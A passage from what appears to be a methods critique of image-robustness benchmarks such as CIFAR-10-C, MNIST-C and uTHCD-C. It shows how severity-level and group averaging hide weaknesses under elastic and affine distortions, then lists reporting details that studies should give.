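Sabour and colleagues report only level 5 for CIFAR-100-C. Doing the same here would put the first of these networks 15 points ahead. It would also hide that network's weakness under affine distortion, because the distortion is strongest at level 1.

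Averages over groups of corruptions remove even more detail. For example, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reports a gain of 7 to 8 points on the "digital" group, but there could be no gain on elastic_transform if the other three corruptions gained about 10 points each. A 15-point change at one level of elastic_transform changes the mean over all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C by 0.2 points.

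### What a study should state

A study with elastic or affine distortions should give the following details:

- **The displacement field.** State the smoothing width, the amplitude and the typical displacement in pixels, and whether any limit applies before or after smoothing. "Max. displacement" in uTHCD-C leaves this open.
- **The affine parameters.** Give the range, the way of drawing from it and the order of operations. "±30°" has two readings.
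- **Border and interpolation.** Five of the six papers that made their own images do not state a border rule.
- **What each name means.** "Scale" changes the size of a digit in MNIST-C and the resolution of a character in uTHCD-C.
- **Seeds or stored images.** Every model should receive the same distorted images, unlike the network that Kayyam and colleagues tested on changing test sets.
- **Classes and angles.** Say whether 6s and 9s remain in a test with large rotations.
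- **Geometric changes in training.** The random rotations behind the uTHCD-C results may explain part of the high elastic accuracy.
- **Each distortion at each level, in numbers.** The overall mean puts the capsule network last on MNIST-C, and an average over elastic_transform mixes two kinds of distortion.
- **The contents of every average.** Mu and Gilmer's means include clean digits, and their relative mCE depends heavily on brightness.
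- **Variation for each distortion.** Report the spread over training runs separately from the spread over new random distortions. The elastic column of uTHCD-C has neither.
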